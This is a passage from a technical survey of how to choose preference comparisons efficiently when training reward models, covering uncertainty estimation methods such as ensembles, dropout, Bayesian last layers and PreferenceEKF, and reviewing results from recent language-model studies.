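With $\beta = 0.6$, a gain of 0.1 in $R_D$ offsets a loss of 0.15 in $R_H$. Suppose one policy has $R_H = 1$ and $R_D = 0.3$, and another has $R_H = 0.7$ and $R_D = 0.8$. The first is closer to what people want, but its combined reward is 0.58 and the second's is 0.76, so training favours the second. With $\beta$ below 0.375, training would favour the first.

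The two terms often agree early on. If all the stored policies are bad, a good one is easy to tell apart from them. But so is an even worse one, and only $R_H$ favours the good one.

The conflict grows as good policies accumulate. If ten of 20 stored policies are close to ideal, people can't choose between those ten and another ideal policy, so the new policy's $R_D$ is at most 0.5. A policy that people could confidently rank below all 20 would have an $R_D$ of 1. This gives the bad policy an advantage of at least 0.3 in combined reward, enough to offset a loss of 0.75 in $R_H$. Whether the bad policy gets the higher combined reward depends on the scale of $R_H$, and labels from someone who never errs don't determine that scale.

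The researchers varied $\beta$. Higher values led to more exploration, but very high ones made it harder to reach the target. A value of 0.6 worked well at all three thresholds. But the researchers measured the lowest error of any policy learned so far. With ten questions per round, 300 comparisons produce 30 policies. They could identify the best one because they knew the target, but a real user wouldn't know it and would need another way to choose.

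So the experiments measure how $\beta$ affects the search for a good policy, but not how far it moves a typical policy, or the last one, away from what people want. An obvious solution is to train one final policy with $\beta = 0$ once the questions are finished. Comparing that policy with the last one trained at $\beta = 0.6$ would also show how much worse the term makes the final policy.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) uses another way to limit how much return is given up for variety. It trains three policies side by side on one learned reward. One of them, the anchor, maximises only that reward, so the user always has a policy that gives up nothing for variety. The other two also get a bonus for visiting states that reveal which policy is acting, but each gets it only while its return is at least 90% of the anchor's. Below that level, it trains on the learned reward alone.

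### How far apart the behaviours should be

Driss and colleagues also compared their method, PB², with QPA, which helps show when variety is useful. Their simulated labeller answered at random if two returns were within a chosen percentage of each other. When it could judge every pair, PB² and QPA performed about equally well on simulated walking and running tasks. When it guessed on returns within 10% of each other, PB² reached a return of about 750 on Walker walk, compared with about 400 for QPA.

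Variety also helped when the policy was stuck. In one navigation task, both methods began with the same four answers, which made the wrong region look attractive. After 20 answers, QPA's policy was still stuck there, while one of PB²'s policies had found the way to the goal. In another test, PB² had an average return of −211 with four comparisons, against −406 for QPA. With ten comparisons, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127. There were only five runs per method, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

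Comparing behaviours close to the current policy therefore makes sense when the policy is improving steadily and labellers can see small differences. More distant comparisons are better when labellers can't see the improvements, or when the policy has settled on mediocre behaviour. *SENIOR* (2025) tries to get some of the benefits of both by rewarding a single policy for visiting states that people seem to like but it has rarely visited. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for language models, where varied responses help a model explore and high-quality ones help refine it.

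A comparison can also be meaningless when the two clips show different stages of a task. If one clip shows a robot arm reaching for a drawer and another shows it pulling the drawer open, the labeller may prefer the second just because it comes later in the task. *STAIR* (2025) filters out such pairs by estimating how many steps separate the states in the two clips. Drawing pairs from recent behaviour doesn't prevent this, because both clips may come from the same policy.

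DAPPER learns quickly even though half of every pair comes from an old policy. Its results probably differ from Hu and colleagues' because its reward model works with only two to six features. An answer about a robot that stands far too high also helps to show how high a good one should stand. The reward models in Hu and colleagues' tests had to learn from the robot's full state, where an answer about an early fall may give almost no information about how to walk faster. Asking about old behaviour is useful only if the reward model can apply the answer to what the policy does now.

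## Estimating how unsure a neural reward model is

Information gain and most of the other scores are averages over the reward functions that are still plausible. Training a neural network usually produces only one such function, although many others would fit the same answers and disagree about behaviour that nobody has labelled. A program that chooses comparisons for a neural reward model therefore needs an approximate way to sample from the posterior over reward functions, and a poor approximation can make its choices no better than random.

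### Training several networks

An *ensemble* is a handful of networks trained separately on the same answers. Each starts from different random parameters and often trains on a different random resample of the data. The program treats each network as one draw from the posterior and puts their predictions into the two-term formula for information gain. The networks' predictions have to be similar for behaviour like that in the labelled clips, but can differ elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble, as did Feng and colleagues in DUO. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train as one, and five draws approximate the posterior only coarsely.

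Training several language models from scratch is too expensive for most developers, so they usually build an ensemble by copying one pretrained model several times, giving each copy a new random output layer and fine-tuning it. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested such ensembles on people's comparisons of summaries. For each label, they drew 16 random comparisons and picked the one on which the ensemble's predictions differed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

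To find the cause, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human labels and let it answer in place of people, so that they knew the correct probability for every pair. With three members, the ensemble's disagreement about a pair had a rank correlation of about 0.25 with its actual error, and with 42 members the correlation was still only 0.36. They suspect that the members were too alike because they all came from one language model. If so, the problem is hard to avoid, because starting from a pretrained model also lets a reward model learn from so few labels.

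### When the members share a mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found good evidence for this explanation. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when one reward model was used to pick the best of several responses, models that shared its pretraining also tended to overrate the chosen response, while those with different pretraining scored it significantly lower.

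Ensembles with separate pretraining were more robust, but their members still shared some errors, such as scoring formulaic answers too highly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also distinguishes independent errors, which an ensemble can remove, from shared errors, which it cannot.

An ensemble can underestimate how informative a question is when its members share an error. Suppose an ensemble rates two responses equally on average, and each member's estimate of the gap between them contains a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 and an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only the individual errors show up as disagreement, so the estimated information gain is 0.10 bits under the Gaussian approximation by Houlsby and colleagues, when the correct figure is about 0.55. The program will therefore choose another question whose gain is correctly estimated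 at 0.28 bits. Adding more members with the same shared error doesn't help.

Overestimating a question's value usually does less lasting harm than underestimating it, because the program selects the question and the labeller's answer helps correct the estimate. The program may never select a question whose value it underestimates, so that mistake remains. Choosing a few questions at random helps guard against this.

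### Dropout

Dropout produces many reward functions from one network. It switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. It stays on during prediction, so each random pattern of missing units gives a slightly different reward function. Drawing a hundred reward functions takes a hundred passes through one network, which requires much less computation than training a hundred networks.

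The weakness is that the spread of the predictions has little to do with how many labels there are. Suppose the program applies dropout just before a linear output layer, switches off the same units for both options in a pair, and scales up the remaining units to compensate. The variance of the predicted gap in reward is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2\, d_i^2$$

where $p$ is the share of units switched off, $d_i$ is the difference in unit $i$ between the two options, and $w_i$ is that unit's weight. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula. New labels reduce the variance only if they happen to shrink the weights, while raising $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5 more than doubles it with no change in the evidence.

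Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared dropout with ensembles on recorded behaviour. The table shows their average results over the five tasks they chose because the reward mattered there. A score of 100 equals the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

| How the program chose questions | Average score |
|---|---|
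| At random | 87 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 98 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 102 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 72 |
| Dropout, information gain | 69 |

Dropout did worse than random choice in nine of its ten results. Without one kitchen task, information gain with an ensemble loses its lead and is about level with random choice. Each result is an average of only three runs.

### A Bayesian last layer

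A Gaussian process provides a posterior directly, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of answers. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) tested one on a ten-dimensional problem, and it ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. Their neural-network method completed all 4,000.

One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train a single network and then use the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters. The width of the Gaussian depends on how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change. If a small change to a parameter makes the labellers' answers much less probable, those answers have determined the parameter well.

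Measuring this curvature takes a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. A network with 70 million parameters would need about $5 \times 10^{15}$ entries. Cercola and colleagues therefore apply the approximation only to the last layer, whose roughly 512 parameters need about 262,000. The earlier layers turn each response into a list of features $z$, and the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. With $d = z_A - z_B$ for each pair, the curvature and the resulting uncertainty are

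$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} \sigma'(\text{gap})\; d\, d^{\top}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}\big[r(A) - r(B)\big] = d^{\top} H^{-1} d$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the certainty before any labels are collected, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function at the predicted gap in reward. The slope is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.045 for a gap of 3.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the labelled pairs differ by 1 in a single feature. After 12 labels for evenly matched pairs, the standard deviation of that feature's weight falls from 1 to 0.5. After 12 labels for pairs with a predicted gap of 3, it falls only to 0.81, because predictable answers add little information. Some programs leave out the slope to update $H$ with less computation after each answer. The standard deviation then falls to 0.28 in both cases, which greatly overstates the information gained from the predictable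 answers.

This method also treats the features as certain. If two responses differ only in ways that the earlier layers don't represent, $d$ is zero. The program then assigns no uncertainty to its estimate that the responses are equally good, even if it has no labels.

To choose a pair, Cercola and colleagues draw one reward function from the posterior and take the response it scores highest. They pick a rival using a weighted mix of two scores, one favouring strong responses and the other favouring responses whose chance of winning is most uncertain. They tested this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model in place of human labellers. After 1,400 comparisons, accuracy was between 57.7% and 59.7%, depending on the mix, compared with 56.1% for pairs chosen at random.

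In a longer run with 3,500 comparisons, the best mix reached 63.5% and random choice 54.9%. But that mix gave no weight to uncertainty when it picked the rival, and the mix that used only uncertainty reached 58.7%. Comparing strong responses may therefore explain more of the improvement than the uncertainty estimate does. Chance may also explain much of it, because each setting was run only once and random choice did worse than it had with fewer labels.

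### Many heads on one language model

An *epistemic neural network* takes an index number as an extra input and gives a different plausible reward function for each index. In reward models, the index usually selects one of many small output networks, called heads, that share a language model. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) describes an early version.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, put 100 such heads on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks, one that keeps its random starting parameters and one that learns from the labels. Training makes the sum fit the labelled comparisons, but the heads still disagree on other comparisons because their fixed networks differ. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

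For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. The program requests a label for the pair on which the heads' predicted probabilities vary most. If every head predicts 50%, the variance is zero, so this rule, like information gain, avoids pairs that are merely hard to judge. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral."

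With a simulated labeller, the whole system needed less than a tenth as many labels as conventional training, though part of that reduction came from updating the policy continuously. The heads all use features from the same language model, so gaps in those features can still affect every head.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also puts small heads on a frozen language model, but it uses the mean and standard deviation across heads to calculate an upper and a lower bound for each response's score. It then combines the bounds for two responses into a range for the probability that one beats the other.

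Such ranges are misleading if the heads have different zero points, which comparisons alone don't determine. Suppose one head scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 11 and 10. Both heads give the first response a 73% chance of winning. But the standard deviation of each response's score is about 7, so with bounds one standard deviation either side of the mean, the range runs from almost 0% to almost 100%. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls this step crucial but often overlooked.

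### Updating a small posterior after each answer

When a new answer arrives, most of these methods need further training on all the answers so far. PreferenceEKF, the method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, needs only the new one. It works in four steps:

1. Train the network briefly on a few labelled pairs (eight in the main tests) and save its parameters at 200 points along the way.
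2. Find the 200 main directions in which the saved parameters vary. They define a subspace, and each position in it corresponds to a complete set of network parameters.
3. Start with a Gaussian belief about the right position.
4. After each answer, update the belief with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics for estimating something from a series of noisy measurements.

The HalfCheetah network has about 5,400 parameters, so the covariance matrix of a Gaussian over all of them would have 29 million entries, compared with 40,000 for a Gaussian over the subspace.

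Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the belief, $\hat p$ the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A, and $h$ the gradient of $\hat p$ with respect to the position. If $y$ is 1 when the labeller picks A and 0 otherwise, a simplified form of the update is

$$K = \frac{\Sigma h}{h^{\top}\Sigma h + v}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + K\,(y - \hat p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K h^{\top} \Sigma$$

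A surprising answer moves the mean further. The designer chooses $v$, the assumed noise in an answer, and the researchers used 0.07 for every question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the variance of an answer to an evenly matched question is 0.25, so 0.07 understates the noise in close judgements. For example, if the only parameter is the gap in reward and its variance starts at 1, an answer to an evenly matched question removes 47% of that variance when $v = 0.07$ but only 20% when $v = 0.25$. The method was sensitive to all its noise settings. When updates were too strong, predictions improved over the first few questions and then steadily got worse.

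The main tests used 12 control tasks, with 12 runs per task and 60 simulated answers per run. The researchers measured how well each reward model predicted new comparisons as it learned. In the table's first results column, a positive number means that choosing questions by information gain was better than choosing them at random.

| Method | Benefit of choosing questions | PreferenceEKF's lead over it |
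|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (not significant) | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Sampling the last layer's parameters | 0.03 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.25 |

PreferenceEKF learned faster than most of the alternatives, but it did about as well with random questions as with chosen ones, so its advantage comes mainly from how it learns from answers. The ensemble, which started from a lower level, benefited most from choosing its questions.

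PreferenceEKF was also much faster. A run took 12 minutes, compared with roughly an hour for the ensemble, 355 minutes for the Laplace approximation and 780 minutes for sampling the last layer. When the researchers cut the other methods' training to match, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn. The networks were tiny, though, and it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of a language model.

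### Checking the probabilities

A reward model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that people prefer A in about 70% of the pairs for which it predicts 70%. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into bins and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{observed share}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $m$. PreferenceEKF had the lowest error of the five methods in a test on one walking task.

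Calibration is necessary but doesn't show whether the model can distinguish uncertainty due to limited data from noise. An average prediction of 50% can be calibrated whether an ensemble's members all agree on it or are split between 95% and 5%, but only the split suggests that a label would be informative. Gleave and Irving's ensemble, for example, made well-calibrated average predictions, but disagreement among its members was a poor guide to its errors. *UBP2* (2026), a planning method for control tasks, measures its reward ensemble's uncertainty with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is designed to exclude noise.

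*RewardUQ* also checks the bounds. An upper bound counts as wrong if people prefer the response more often than the bound allows. A model could pass this test by always giving a range from 0% to 100%, so the comparison adds a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction is confident if the ranges for the two responses' rewards don't overlap. With $a$ for accuracy and $c_+$ and $c_-$ for the shares of all pairs that are confidently right and confidently wrong, the score is

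$$\frac{c_+}{a + 0.2\,(1-a)} - \frac{c_-}{(1-a) + 0.2\,a}$$

Two models that are both 80% accurate can get different scores. One that is confidently right on 50% of pairs and confidently wrong on 5% scores 0.46, while one that is confidently right on 70% and confidently wrong on 15% scores 0.42.

The comparison covered ensembles of heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters (small add-on modules that adjust the whole language model), dropout and a Bayesian last layer. The Bayesian last layer performed best in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

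The starting model mattered more than the method. Some reward models started from Qwen3, a general language model, and others from versions of it that Skywork had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from the Skywork versions greatly helped the Bayesian last layer and the ensemble of heads, which can't change the features they receive. Both did worse than the methods that adjust the language model itself when they started from Qwen3. Most earlier studies had used general models, so they may have underestimated how well uncertainty methods that need little compute can work.

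That advice is useful when a suitable reward model already exists. Whether it helps with unusual preferences is less clear, because the features learned from 26 million ordinary comparisons may leave out what matters. *RewardUQ* also didn't test whether better scores lead to better questions.

### Comparing chosen questions with random ones

The most direct test is to train the same reward model twice with the same number of labels, once on the highest-scoring pairs and once on random pairs, and compare the two on new pairs. If they do equally well, the uncertainty estimates or the formula that uses them may be poor, or all the available pairs may be about equally informative. Gleave and Irving's test with known probabilities examined the quality of the uncertainty estimates separately.

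Simulated labellers can make results look better than they would be with people. In the PreferenceEKF experiments that used labels from crowdworkers, none of the five methods predicted preferences well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. The researchers think the workers wanted different things, which a single reward function can't represent.

The return of the final policy is a less reliable test. Shin and colleagues replaced the true rewards in common datasets of recorded behaviour with a constant and found that many of the resulting policies were just as good. On one Hopper dataset, the policy's return was 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with the constant. In such a task, the return can't show which reward model is better.

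## Results with language models

In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that a reward model learned no more from chosen comparisons than from random ones, which suggested that these selection methods might not work well for language models. Later results differ. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a language model trained with fewer than 20,000 labels matched one trained conventionally with 200,000. A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit over random choice from a selection method that took 20 times as long. Both results are probably right, because the teams tested different selection rules against different baselines and used the labels differently.

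### What changes when the policy is a language model

With language models, a query is a prompt with two responses, and the number of possible queries is huge. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, drew 500 prompts at a time with ten responses to each. That gives 22,500 pairs of responses to the same prompt, or about 12.5 million pairs if labellers can also compare responses across prompts.

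Labels also arrive in batches, so a rule that scores each pair separately can again pick near-copies of one question.

Another difference is that a pretrained language model already writes sensible answers, whereas a simulated robot's early behaviour is mostly useless. It matters a great deal which clips of the robot people see, but two of the language model's responses picked at random may be well worth comparing. This leaves less room for a selection rule to improve on random choice.

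### Variety among the prompts

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attributed part of Gleave and Irving's result to repetition. They tried plain information gain on recorded human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The dataset had 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 different prompts, and about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct.

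Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score:

$$\text{score}(x, y_1, y_2) = \hat U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\, \hat H(\text{prompts chosen so far, plus } x)$$

Here $\hat U$ is the information gain about the reward, estimated with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. $\hat H$ is the entropy of the chosen prompts. It is high when the prompts are spread widely over the language model's internal features.

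To estimate the entropy term, the program measures how far each prompt is from its nearest neighbours in the whole collection, then counts the prompts within that distance that it has already chosen. A prompt in a sparse region gets a high score, and each chosen neighbour lowers that score. The counts don't depend on the labeller's answers, so the program can update them while it fills a batch.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict new human choices equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were absent from its training data. Plain information gain did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts but did help on the news articles. The reduction on Reddit posts stayed at 31% to 33% when Melo and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

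They measured only how well the reward model predicted people's choices and didn't train a policy on it. The benefit also depends on the pool of comparisons. If a developer uses each prompt only once, the pool has no repeated prompts, although some may still be very similar.

### Fisher information

Shen and colleagues score a whole batch of pairs at once. For each pair $i$ in batch $\mathcal{C}$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two responses in the features that feed the reward model's last layer, and $\hat p_i$ the predicted probability that the labeller picks the first. The score is

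$$S(\mathcal{C}) = \det\Big(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, d_i\, d_i^{\top}\Big)$$

The matrix inside the determinant is the *Fisher information*, the same curvature that the Laplace approximation uses for a last layer. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of plausible last-layer weights, so the rule approximates information gain about those weights.

A pair contributes more when its responses differ a lot, which $d_i$ measures, and when the labeller's answer is hard to predict, which $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ measures. Suppose two responses differ in a single feature with a weight of 1, so that the difference in the feature equals the predicted gap in reward. The pair contributes 0.06 when the gap is 0.5 and 0.17 when it is 5. The contribution peaks at 0.44 when the gap is 2.4, where the labeller picks the better response 92% of the time. A pair can contribute more than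 0.44 if its responses differ greatly in several features whose effects on the reward cancel out.

Choosing pairs by the determinant also favours variety among them. Suppose there are two features, and the starting belief adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix. Two pairs that each contribute 0.44 give a determinant of 1.88 if both concern the same feature and 2.07 if they concern different ones.

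Finding the best batch exactly is infeasible, so the program calculates how much the determinant for the whole pool would fall if each pair had slightly less weight, and picks the pairs with the largest falls. This is fast, but it compares each pair with the pool and not with the rest of the batch, so it can pick two near-copies of an unusual pair.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and Anthropic's collections of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models supplied the labels. Two versions of the Fisher-information rule made learning most efficient and gave the most stable results. They worked better with small batches than large ones. The rules that did worse included picking the pair with the largest predicted gap and a batch version of information gain about all the parameters.

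The tests measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to a prompt, and how good its top choice was. As with BAL-PM, nobody trained a policy on the results.

### Asking only about unsettled pairs

Fisher information counts uncertainty even when it no longer affects the prediction. Suppose a reward model estimates the gap between two responses as 3, give or take 2, and the gap between another two as 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so we already know which response people prefer. We don't yet know this for the second pair, because its range includes zero.

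Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, base a simple rule on this. The program picks the pair with the highest *remaining uncertainty*:

$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = \text{half-width of the range} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the program selects the second for labelling. A similar correction would improve IDRL's choice of policies, which doesn't account for how large a difference probably is.

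Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee. Its goal is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in the pool. The main term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\, \max_{z}\; \frac{z^{\top} H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^{\top}\theta^*)^2}$$

Here $z$ is the difference in features for a pair, $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights, $\lambda$ is the share of labels each pair receives, and $H(\lambda)$ is the resulting Fisher information. The numerator measures uncertainty about a pair's reward gap, and the denominator is the square of the true gap. The bound therefore depends on how close in reward the pairs in a particular pool are, while earlier guarantees for this kind of problem covered only the worst case.

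For example, suppose a pool has 100 pairs that each depend on a separate feature, and the true gap is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a rule that only reduces uncertainty needs about $100/0.1^2$, or 10,000 labels, because it keeps collecting labels for all 100 pairs until the closest one is settled. The simple rule needs about $100 + 1/0.1^2$, or 200.

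The guarantee's dependence on $\rho^*$ is also close to the best possible. If no true gap exceeds 3, $\rho^*$ is at most 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in a lower bound that applies to every method. The full bound has further terms, and the proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

In tests on recorded human choices from Anthropic's collections, reward models trained on comparisons selected by the simple rule predicted new choices more accurately, averaged over 50 runs, than those trained using five alternative rules. Fisher-information selection did well early but improved little later. Picking the pair with the smallest estimated gap gave slow progress at first but eventually almost caught up. Zhao and Jun then used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses. Two larger reward models gave the highest average ratings to responses picked by the simple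 rule's reward model, although its lead over Fisher-information selection was small and some of the differences could be due to chance.

Ranking every pair correctly is a questionable goal if the aim is a good policy. In the pool of 100 pairs, half of the 200 labels go to the one pair where a mistake does the least harm. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all responses well, not only find the best one, but they leave open how its accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

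### Pairs with a large difference in quality

Melikidze and colleagues tested selection rules in a system called ActiveUltraFeedback, in which 30 language models answer each prompt, a rule picks two of the responses, and another language model judges them. The researchers used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

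The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The gain for policies is an average over four benchmarks, and the gain for reward models is on RewardBench 2, an accuracy test. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and below 2 points for reward models as noise.

| How the program picked the two responses | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
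| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| The favourites of two sampled reward functions | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One sampled function's favourite and another's least favourite | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model, with no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The best policies came from pairs with a large difference in quality. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random ones. But a label on such a pair usually provides little information, because the program can already predict the answer. The method in the last row assumes that the larger model's response is better, so it gets no information from a judge, yet it produced the best policy and the worst reward model.

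DPO trains directly on each pair, making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A good response paired with a poor one shows clearly how to change the policy, but a pair of excellent responses does not, no matter how uncertain the program is about which is better.

The results for the most uncertain pairs are only weak evidence against information gain, because the rule used the ranges described earlier, which can be misleading when the heads have different zero points. The advantage of large gaps varied with the training method. Random pairs worked much better under two alternatives to DPO than under DPO itself, though they needed a large dataset. The savings are only in labels, since generating 30 responses to every prompt takes a lot of computing.

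### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. The labeller was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. For each pair, it calculated two rewards and drew an answer at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. They compared four methods:

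| Method | Source of the responses | Pair shown to the labeller | When the policy is updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random | Once all labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | Random | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
| Online | The current policy | Two of 16 responses at random | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The current policy | The most uncertain of 120 pairs | After every 64 labels |

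The information-directed method picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the reward model's 100 heads. After each batch of 64 answers, it updates the reward model and then the policy. The policy update uses the reward model's predictions on the labelled prompts and on 64 unlabelled ones.

This variance is closely related to information gain, but the two can rank pairs differently. Suppose half the heads give the first response a 40% chance of winning and half give it 60%. The variance is 0.010 and the information gain is 0.03 bits. If half instead give it 80% and half give it 99%, the variance falls slightly to 0.009, but the information gain rises to 0.08 bits. The variance rule therefore undervalues some comparisons where one response is the clear favourite.

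During an update, the policy becomes more or less likely to produce a response $Y$ depending on how it compares with another response $Y'$. Leaving out a penalty for changing too fast, the strength of the push is

$$P(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

If the reward model gives $Y$ a 70% chance of winning, the push without $\epsilon$ is +0.2 for $Y$ and −0.2 for $Y'$. The small positive number $\epsilon$, called the *affirmative nudge*, makes every sampled response slightly more likely. Without it, the policy improved for a while and then got much worse. A lower learning rate delayed the decline but also reduced performance.

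Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't show exactly why. It may work by keeping the policy from drifting into unusual text. The program samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step, so making all the samples more likely keeps probability on those tokens.

The measure of success was how often the simulated labeller preferred the trained policy's response over the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000.

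The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates $w$ of each method as the number of labels $n$ grew:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The fitted curves predict that a million labels under the new method would match a billion under offline training. A billion is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment, so a small error in $b$ would change the prediction a lot. If the ratio between the two methods' values of $b$ were 10% lower, and the saving at 20,000 labels were still tenfold, the saving at a million labels would be about 430-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The prediction also depends on both win rates continuing to rise towards 100%.

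### How much came from the choice of pair

The tenfold saving is the combined effect of four differences between the whole system and offline training: where the responses come from, how often the policy changes, whether there is a nudge, and which pair the labeller sees.

Comparing the online and information-directed methods is the fair test of query choice. Both generate 16 responses from the current policy, update after every 64 labels and use the nudge, but the online method picks two of the 16 at random. The information-directed method also has a more complex reward head, but this head did not improve the other methods when the researchers added it to them. The difference in performance therefore comes almost entirely from how the pair is chosen.

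The online method with random pairs did much better than offline training, as one would expect if asking about outdated behaviour wastes labels. The information-directed method did better still. Asghari and colleagues describe the gains from both online learning and uncertainty-guided choice as enormous, but they do not report how many labels the choice of pair saves by itself. We therefore cannot credit query choice with a tenfold saving.

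The simulation also favours the method in some ways. The labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the reward model assumes, and all the answers come from one consistent set of preferences. The same simulator judges the final policies, so a policy that exploits the simulator's errors would still get a high win rate.

### When random pairs did as well

Oh and colleagues tested a selection rule in online DPO, which trains a policy on fresh comparisons of its own responses without a separate reward model. They used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three tasks: being harmless, being helpful and following general instructions. Each task had 10,000 examples. They gave selected and random pairs the same labelling budget and ran nearly every setting three times.

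The labels came from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model; Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong one; Beaver-7B, which specialises in safety; and three versions of GPT-5, which served as higher-quality judges. The researchers tracked the policy's win rate against the starting model, as well as its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check that it hadn't lost other abilities.

Their selection rule has two stages. It first keeps the prompts $x$ with the highest estimated entropy, calculated from $M$ sampled responses:

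$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln \pi(y_m \mid x)$$

It then picks the pairs with the largest *implicit reward margin*. DPO treats a response's increase in log probability since the start of training as its reward, so the margin between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

$$\beta\,\left|\ln\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right|$$

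where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model.

Neither stage measures information gain. The entropy measures how varied the policy's responses are, not uncertainty about people's preferences. A request for a poem has high entropy even if everyone agrees on what makes a good one. The sum also grows with length, so the rule tends to favour prompts with long answers. A large margin means the policy already strongly favours one response, so the label will often confirm what it has learned. At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so every margin is zero and the second stage cannot distinguish between pairs.

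The paper's tables cover 27 combinations of judge, task and policy. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of them, including all six with a GPT-5 judge, where they led by 3 to 19 points.

| Judge, task and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
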